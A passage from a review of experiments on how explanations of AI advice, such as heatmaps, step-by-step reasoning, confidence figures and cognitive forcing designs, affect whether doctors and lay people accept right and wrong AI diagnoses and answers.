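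The 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when the AI showed only its prediction, 21.6 with heatmaps, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with written explanations. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only the AI's prediction. Its average gain was the highest, but the difference between the prediction alone and the written explanations could easily be due to chance.

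When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of help. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist wrong advice because they check it against their own knowledge, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, calls expertise a firewall. The figures do not justify such a strong claim, because wrong advice can lower accuracy only by replacing right answers, and these doctors had few right answers to replace. If they had followed every piece of wrong advice, their accuracy on those photographs would have fallen by about 11.5 points at most, assuming the photographs were no easier than the rest, whereas lay people's could have fallen by about 70. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also have followed bad advice without any change in accuracy.

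The researchers tried to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task by giving 320 medical students the same photographs as the doctors. They classed anyone who got nothing right when the AI was wrong as deferential, and found more deferential people among the students than among the doctors (p = 0.037). But on a task this hard, people can meet that definition without deferring to the AI. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting two photographs in a row wrong. The students may have trusted the AI more, or they may just have known less about skin diseases.

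The doctors also often did not follow the AI's advice when it was right. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right in about a third of cases, while the AI was right in about four fifths. The right diagnosis appeared in 59.6% of their lists, often in second or third place. Their caution would have been sensible in a clinic, because the researchers had selected photographs on which the AI did well. In the researchers' own tests, its balanced accuracy on the four main diseases was only 47.8%.

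Written explanations may also have helped the doctors judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. A family doctor who can tell when her diagnosis is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist, which is often the right decision even if she can't name the disease.

### When the advice appears

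In the same study, half the participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice immediately, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ detectably, among either lay people or doctors.

The preprint's abstract nevertheless says that showing the advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The evidence is that the share of deferential people was higher among those who saw the advice first. The difference was 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and 19 points among doctors with written explanations. The study had eight combinations of explanation and order, with about 19 doctors in each, so 19 points correspond to three or four doctors. The abstract of the published version, in Stanford University's list of publications,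 says more cautiously that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one has seen.

Early advice can also help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite research in which doctors benefited more from suggestions they received before forming a hypothesis than from later ones. The two findings are compatible, because an early suggestion could influence a doctor more strongly whether it is right or wrong.

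### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each. Every case included a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4 as either a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2).

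| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first diagnosis) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

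The main difficulty, shown in the first row, is that each format required a different prompt, which changed the diagnosis as well as the explanation. In one case, a woman who had long been blind in one eye had a mass behind it and tumours in her liver and spine. The cause was a melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step output named it, while the ranked list put another kind of cancer first and didn't mention melanoma. Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning therefore had better advice as well as more explanation.

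The short answer was right in 15 of the 20 cases and the step-by-step answer in 16. If the step-by-step answer was right in the same 15 cases and one more, the extra case could account for at most five of the 7.2 points. The researchers tried to control for this difference in two ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did better than the short answer (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all formats, radiologists scored 89.6% with the short answer, 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with the step-by-step reasoning, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this second analysis leaves out the cases in which the advice made the most difference, but those are also the cases in which the effects of format and quality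 of advice are hardest to separate.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their view that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors. When a wrong diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if they saw the step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time if they saw the short answer. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was incorrect than when it was correct. Radiologists checking the reasoning closely would probably have hesitated more over a faulty explanation. The main difference between the two formats is that radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed more of the right diagnoses that came with incorrect explanations.

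The contrast with the ranked list is much larger. Radiologists followed the list's first diagnosis 80.0% of the time even when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. The researchers suggest that doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses because five named options look complete. In the eye case, for example, none of the four alternatives to the first diagnosis was right. The alternatives don't seem to have encouraged doubt, whereas arguments for and against an answer did so slightly in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

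The short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes repeated findings from the case description, so the experiment compares a long explanation with a short one or none. In every format, GPT-4 alone did better than the radiologists it advised.

### Heatmaps and boxes on scans

The most favourable result for heatmaps comes from a 2026 mammogram study in *European Radiology*, led by Filippo Pesapane. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category.

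The timing of the altered recommendation made little difference to how often the radiologists followed it. When they saw it before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they saw it after a first reading, they changed a correct judgment to match it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%) without heatmaps and in 31 of 180 (17.2%) with them.

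The reduction is hard to interpret because every radiologist saw the heatmaps last. By then, they had read each mammogram twice and had already worked with this AI on all of them. Even if they had forgotten the individual images, they could have learned that the AI's recommendations were often slightly off. The researchers could have ruled this out by showing the heatmaps to half the radiologists in the second session. There were also only two radiologists at each level of experience, so the largest improvement, from 41.7% to 20.0% among the least experienced, could reflect the habits of two people.

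The artificial errors may have made the heatmaps more revealing than they would be in practice. If the researchers changed only the recommendation, the heatmap still showed what the network had responded to. A radiologist might have seen bright red over a lump that the recommendation called probably harmless, and noticed the mismatch. When a network makes its own mistake, the same faulty processing produces the heatmap, so the heatmap may fit the wrong answer well.

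Jabbour and colleagues tested heatmaps in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute breathing failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased models' heatmaps marked parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have warned the clinicians.

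The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary models raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Even the upper end of that interval is well below the 11.3 points lost. The trial's weakness is that clinicians judged written cases online, with no patient to examine and little reason to investigate the AI.

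Another experiment compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays with advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Half the physicians saw boxes around the suspicious areas (a local explanation, which is about that particular X-ray). The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease (a global explanation, which is about how the AI works in general). When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they reached the correct diagnosis 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical X-rays.

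Boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, though the drop could be due to chance. At these rates, boxes are the better choice for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. But they did not make physicians better at catching errors. Physicians with boxes spent less time on the advice and agreed with it faster, whether it was right or wrong, and they did not rate it as more useful. Since everyone saw an explanation, the experiment didn't test whether boxes are better than none. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the typical X-rays by hand to imitate a good AI, so a real AI's explanations might be less precise.

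Boxes and other markings may matter most to doctors who are not used to reading scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier experiment, led by Susanne Gaube, in which annotated advice significantly improved how internists and emergency doctors read chest X-rays but helped radiologists only slightly. But in the experiment with boxes and typical X-rays, when the advice was right, boxes helped radiologists only if the AI expressed low confidence, and helped the other physicians only if it expressed high confidence. Radiologists may need help only with difficult cases, while doctors with less practice may rely on the AI's expressed confidence. Because there are so many possible combinations of explanation, confidence and specialty, this pattern needs confirmation before anyone builds a system around it.

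In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues compared written explanations with heatmaps as 85 doctors and medical students analysed chest X-rays with an AI's help. Written explanations caused significant over-reliance on the AI, and adding a heatmap reduced it. Fluent text can therefore mislead people with medical training too. The effect also depended on whether the explanation was correct and whether its quality matched that of the advice. A good explanation beside a wrong answer is especially dangerous because it gives the doctor a reason to accept that answer.

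### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that marks a region of the image, as a heatmap does, and also names the features it found there. Compared with an AI that gave no explanation, it increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but Xu and colleagues note that it did not make them significantly more accurate. Greater confidence without greater accuracy may not be an improvement, especially if dermatologists also become more confident in their wrong diagnoses.

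A follow-up study did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025), 76 dermatologists judged 16 magnified images of moles. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher when the AI explained its answers than when it didn't, a small but statistically significant difference. This average doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or only accepted more of its right answers.

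Eye tracking showed that dermatologists fixed their eyes on more points when they disagreed with the AI and when the mole was complex. This happened both with and without explanations, so it can't be attributed to the explanations. The researchers interpret it as a sign of mental effort. It could also mean that disagreement made the dermatologists examine the image more closely, as a designer would hope. In the mammography study with overlooked cancers, radiologists looked less at the area where the cancer was. But the AI had flagged nothing there, so they had no visible disagreement to alert them.

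### Why the trials disagree

The studies disagree partly because their errors arose in different ways. In the skin study, GPT-4V had to justify whatever label it was given, so its text always supported the error. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists drew the boxes to fit the advice. An explanation that fits a wrong answer doesn't help a doctor notice the error, unless she already knows enough to reject the answer. In the mammography study, the heatmap may have contradicted the altered recommendation, and the radiologists followed far fewer errors.

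But a visible contradiction doesn't seem to be enough. Clinicians still followed the biased models' advice when the heatmaps marked irrelevant parts of the X-ray. To use that warning, they had to infer from a strange red patch that the model was faulty, and then distrust a diagnosis that might still be right for this patient. A radiologist who sees red over a lump labelled "probably harmless" has a simpler task, because she only has to look at the lump. This fits Müller's review, where heatmaps helped people find faults in a model mainly when that was their task. But no trial has varied the kind of contradiction while keeping the doctors and the scans the same, so this account is plausible but untested.

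Expertise reduced the harm from wrong advice in the mammography studies, but explanations had mixed effects on people with less expertise. Written explanations made lay people follow more wrong labels, while heatmaps seemed to help the least experienced radiologists most. This may be because even a junior radiologist can judge what lies under the red area of a heatmap, whereas someone with no medical training can hardly judge whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter. If so, what matters is whether a person can check the particular claim in an explanation, and for a doctor that may vary from case to case. The primary care doctors in the skin study rarely knew the right diagnosis, so they were probably closer to lay people than their title suggests.

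Heatmaps have not consistently reduced errors, even among specialists. In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists read the same kind of scan that Jabbour and colleagues used, and they overruled slightly fewer of the AI's wrong answers with heatmaps than without them. There is also little evidence on wrong advice, since the physicians who read eight X-rays saw only two errors each, and the doctors in the skin study saw about two or three. Pesapane and colleagues included many more errors, but altering 30% of the advice may have made their radiologists unusually wary.

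Nearly all of these trials measure accuracy by counting correct diagnoses, which treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm. In the skin study, the AI raised lay people's accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 percentage points but made no detectable difference on melanomas (a gain of 0.5 points), so almost all of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. Another tool could produce the same average gain by helping people find more melanomas, or even while making them miss some, and a hospital that compared only overall accuracy could not tell these tools apart.

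## Why do explanations often raise agreement without improving judgment?

Explanations have often led people to accept more of an AI's answers, including wrong ones, without helping them tell which are right. Researchers have proposed several reasons, each with a different prediction about when an explanation should help.

| Account | Why judgment doesn't improve | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
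| Checkability | The explanation doesn't let the user test the answer | Explanations help when they make an answer easier to test |
| Cost and benefit | Checking isn't worth the effort | Explanations help more when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to read and a right answer is worth more |
| Mental shortcuts | People take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence | An empty explanation raises trust about as much as a real one |
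| Information | The explanation contains nothing new that the user can apply | Explanations help only when they bring out something the user had missed |
| Advice itself | The bare answer already makes people defer | Most of the deference appears before anyone adds an explanation |

Several of these accounts can be true at once, but they disagree about particular cases.

### Can the user check the answer?

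Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Anyone can trace the line, and if it never crosses a wall, the answer is right. Without the line, the user has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it.

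A heatmap on a mole doesn't let a doctor check the AI's diagnosis of melanoma. She can see that the red area covers a ragged border, but harmless moles can have ragged borders too.

The same explanation format can let users check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. But if an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the words that influenced it, the label may be wrong even when the highlights are faithful to how the model decided. In Fok and Weld's example, the review praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. For a single decision, they therefore consider faithfulness much less important than checkability.

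If checking is free and never fails, even a poor AI is useful. The user accepts each answer that passes the check and solves the remaining problems alone, so

accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h,

where p is the AI's accuracy and h is the user's own. With an AI that is right only 10% of the time, a user who scores 80% alone would reach 82%, and one who scores 50% alone would reach 55%.

Most checks are less complete than this. A line that crosses a wall doesn't prove the maze has no other path. Similarly, a valid path to one of three exits doesn't show which exit is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. Users could then compare the three lengths, but they would still have to trust that no shorter path exists.

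As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where they judged that it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had been enough without an explanation. The two groups differ sharply, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, and some of their classifications are debatable.

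### Is checking worth the effort?

An explanation that people could check is no use if they don't bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking, not necessarily consciously, against what they stand to gain. A simple inequality expresses the idea. A person checks the AI's answer if

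q × V > c + q × s,

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, V is the value of a right answer, c is the effort of checking, and s is the effort of finding the right answer after the AI's has failed the check.

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a right answer is worth 50 cents, and people value their time at 20 cents a minute, which is what the researchers paid most participants. The expected gain from checking is then 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents. The times used in the following figures are invented.

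| Maze and help | Effort in cents | Gain in cents | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, answer only | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| Large maze, answer only | 20 | 10 | No |
| Large maze, path drawn in | 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 7 | 10 | Yes |
| Large maze, path described in words | 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 19 | 10 | No |
| Large maze, path drawn in, right answer worth 1 cent | 7 | 0.2 | No |

(With the answer only, checking means solving the maze, so s is zero.)

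Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these influences in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. When it was wrong, the path it showed went through a wall.

Drawing the path made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong answers in small mazes (10 × 10 squares) or medium ones (25 × 25), although the researchers had expected an improvement in the medium mazes. In large mazes (50 × 50), it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Directions in words, such as "left, left, up, right", led to more over-reliance than a drawn path and did no better than the answer alone. A bonus of 50 cents for each right answer, instead of 1 cent, also reduced over-reliance.

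In the last study, participants could solve mazes without an explanation for a fixed reward, or with one for a smaller reward. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. People apparently valued explanations most when the explanations saved them the most work.

Ease of checking alone could explain most of these results, but not the effect of the bonus, since money doesn't make a path easier to follow. Effort and reward may also explain why people accepted most of GPT-4o's wrong answers even when its explanations contradicted those answers.

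The maze task suits the theory unusually well, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. In one version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw that version, and software that can detect the AI's error could reject the answer itself. The researchers also tried to keep trust from influencing the results, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and stressing that people could reject them. The studies therefore show that effort and reward matter, but people had less opportunity to use mental shortcuts than they do with many real products.

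### Do people take an explanation as a sign of competence?

People may notice that a system gives reasons without considering whether the reasons are good. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) traces this idea to older psychology research by Langer and colleagues, who found that people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. Langer's group proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

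In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had 30 people use a prototype that gave nutrition advice with a real explanation, an empty one or none. They found that empty explanations could produce similar levels of trust to real ones. With so few people split into three groups, however, the study could easily have missed a difference.

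*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested a subtler kind of empty explanation, a fluent text written for a different case. The task was to classify the size of a prediction model's error. Accuracy was 45.0% without a text, 47.9% with the matching text and 45.8% with the mismatched one, differences small enough to be due to chance. Confidence rose from 3.81 without a text to 3.95 with the matching one (p = 0.002) and 3.90 with the mismatched one, though the latter increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

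*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a reanalysis of an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights can't help anyone check whether a review is fake, but the AI was better at the task than people were, so anything that made them agree with it more would have raised their accuracy.

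Bad explanations can also make people trust or follow an AI less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studied software that acts on explicit beliefs and goals, found that full explanations lowered trust in a trustworthy system compared with no explanation, and suggests that they may have been too long or complex.

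An experiment by Matschak and colleagues linked trust in the AI to switching from right answers to wrong ones. Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with its inputs so that it was right only half the time. Across the groups with and without SHAP scores, participants switched from right to wrong about 1.0 times in 12 tasks on average, and from wrong to right 0.6 times.

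On balance, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. The direct association was −0.255, but trust added 0.211 and the feeling that the AI was responsible added 0.217:

−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173.

This fits the idea that explanations can make people less careful, but the evidence that they caused the harm is weak. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of 200. Participants also answered the questions about trust and responsibility after the tasks, so some may have reported more trust because they had already followed the AI.

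People may also overestimate what an explanation has taught them. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis based on a series of experiments, He (2025) concludes that explanations by analogy and chatbots that answer questions about an AI's decisions may both create this illusion of understanding, which can lead to over-reliance.

### Does the explanation contain anything new?

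Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner. Let x be everything the user can see about the case, such as the photograph of the mole, and let ŷ be the AI's answer. A program computes the explanation z from x and ŷ. If R is the best average score that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ).

An ideal reasoner who has the input and the AI's prediction can already work out whatever an explanation would reveal, so the explanation can't improve the decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* describes explanations as a "garbling" of the input and the prediction, meaning they can lose information but not add any.

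An explanation can help real users even when it would tell an ideal reasoner nothing new. A heatmap can draw a doctor's attention to a small dark patch she overlooked in a photograph, so that she can apply what she knows about moles. Similarly, a path drawn through a maze saves an ordinary person a long search, even though a perfect maze-solver could work it out from the maze alone.

Guo and colleagues also estimated how much useful information people were missing and how much of it each kind of explanation supplied. For fake hotel reviews, highlighted words and similar examples supplied between 26% and 39% of the missing information. For the beer and book reviews that Bansal and colleagues had used, nearly all the explanations supplied almost none, which is consistent with how little they changed accuracy on those reviews. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this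 failure before the experiment, although they applied it only afterwards. The method explains the gain on hotel reviews less well, because random highlights produced most of that gain.

Guo and colleagues reasonably dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when they make an answer checkable. A notice that the AI is often wrong doesn't verify any particular answer, but it can lead users to rely more on their own knowledge. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) likewise recommends judging information by what it reveals about the right decision, not only about the AI's prediction.

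How people combine the AI's information with their own also matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people may give the AI's advice too much or too little weight. One possible mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Explanations seem to invite this mistake. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and a user treats its explanation as a second opinion that is equally reliable. Two independent opinions that agree would be right with a probability of

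0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%.

The explanation comes from the same model and input as the answer, and the model could have produced one for a wrong answer too. The user has become 14 points more confident without learning anything new.

### How much does the answer do by itself?

People may defer to an AI before they see any explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In some experiments, they paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one.

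The table shows how often people said that they didn't know or otherwise gave no real answer.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Prepared AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| The same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| The same, with reminders of the stakes instead of ratings | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
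| AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it. Since people did worse with AI, some must have given up right answers for its wrong ones, rather than only using it to fill gaps in their knowledge.

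Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, as the cost-benefit account predicts, but it didn't remove the effect. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI and money at stake answered correctly 16% of the time, declined to answer 8% of the time, and were wrong the other 76%. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without AI.

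Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked the six questions to defeat it, and several leading models answered most of them correctly. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate if the user had good reason to expect the AI to do better, even if it turns out to be wrong. By that standard, following an AI on film trivia may have been reasonable. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right.

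The experiments show how strongly an answer alone can influence people, but not what an explanation would have added, because they didn't vary explanations. When researchers compare an explanation with a prediction-only condition, people in both groups have seen an answer and may have already made up their minds because of it. To improve their judgment, an explanation then has to make them reconsider, which is harder than giving them another reason to agree.

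### Why the same format helps in one task and fails in another

The best account is that explanations improve judgment when people can use them to check the AI's answer, and often they can't. The effect of a given format varies by task, which it shouldn't if people simply took explanations as a sign of competence. Highlights helped people with large mazes but not with beer reviews. Heatmaps helped factory workers spot missing parts but didn't help laypeople judge dog breeds. Written explanations helped students with LSAT questions but not with picture puzzles, where words are harder to check.

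Under the cost-benefit account, an explanation must also make checking easy enough to be worth the effort. A good explanation may therefore be useless in an easy task, where people can find the answer just as quickly themselves. The information account implies a limit on how much any explanation can help, because people gain nothing from evidence they already use well.

Mental shortcuts are a better explanation for why agreement so often rises when people can't check the answer, especially since random highlights also raise it. A doctor who can't tell whether a ragged border means melanoma may still feel reassured because the system gave a reason.

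The checkability account is still too flexible, because it can explain any result if researchers classify explanations after seeing whether they worked. Fok and Weld classed written arguments about LSAT questions as impossible to check, yet Cohen and colleagues later found that ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students with such questions. Those explanations may have made checking easier by covering every option, much like paths to all three exits of a maze, but this classification comes after the result. Outside the maze tasks, researchers have rarely measured how much easier an explanation makes checking before testing whether it improves decisions.

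## Which designs help people accept good advice and reject bad advice?

People often skip explanations they could have checked, or read ones that give them nothing to check. Designers have tried to change this by making users think before the AI's answer can influence them, marking doubtful answers, showing evidence instead of a verdict, rewriting the explanation, and training the user. Many of these designs make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but fewer do so without also making them less likely to follow correct advice.

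### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think it through. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them which ingredient was highest in carbohydrates and what could replace it without changing the flavour much. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing something else.

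The researchers tested three forcing designs. In one, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then revise it. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient to remove.

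| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, although people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain.

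The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a designer could choose the one that takes users the least time. A doctor who examines the mole anyway needs little extra time to type in her own diagnosis first, whereas a 30-second wait for each of 40 patients would take up 20 minutes of her day.

The paper has limited evidence for the claim in its abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but they did not report significantly less trust or less desire to use the system frequently. The claim rests mainly on correlations showing that people who trusted or liked a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. The same correlations would appear if trusting people follow more wrong advice with any design.

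In Buçinca and colleagues' study, whether forcing helped some people more than others depended on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right ingredient replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. The rise among the rest, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove (21 and 17 percentage points).

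Raees and Papangelis found that attempts to improve reliance had mixed results overall, but that cognitive forcing and designs that make people deliberate had positive effects. They also note that studies often don't consider how task difficulty and user expertise affect the results.

### Showing where the AI is unsure

Cognitive forcing makes people think harder about every answer, while a confidence figure can direct their effort to the doubtful ones. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested both approaches on 108 people who answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally with one of six kinds of additional support. Before they received that support, they gave up 94 of the 203 right answers they had started with when the AI's answer was wrong.

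Accuracy rose significantly among people who saw the AI's confidence next to their own (p = 0.004), but not among those who got questions from the AI meant to make them reflect (p = 0.30). Each design had only 18 users, so the difference between these results could be due to chance and does not establish that confidence figures work better. The abstract also lists text explanations among the designs that improved accuracy, but the results section reports no significant improvement for them.

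A confidence figure applies to a whole answer, but a language model's answer may contain one doubtful step among several sound ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a finer display as part of a comparison of three designs. Their 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Different groups saw different versions of the advice:

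- the ordinary answer with its explanation;
- the same text with a disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information;
- the same text with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink;
- an argument that left the answer implicit, so that people had to work it out.

The highlighting used the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote. Words below about 37% appeared in red and those between 37% and 61% in pink. These probabilities are an imperfect guide to errors. A model may give a word a low probability because it could have phrased a true statement in several ways, and it may give a high probability to every word of a false statement.

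The table shows how often people changed their LSAT answer to match the advice when the two differed. The researchers made half of the advice wrong.

| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 |

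All three designs lowered the share of wrong advice that people followed, though the disclaimer's effect was borderline significant (p = 0.05). To measure appropriate reliance, Bo and colleagues divided the share of right advice followed by the share of wrong advice followed. Only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer, so it did not indicate which ones to doubt. The disclaimer may have prompted people to check the argument themselves. The result may also have been due to chance, since each person answered only two LSAT questions, the researchers made many comparisons, and the disclaimer did not improve the ratio for the jars. Even if the effect is real, people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

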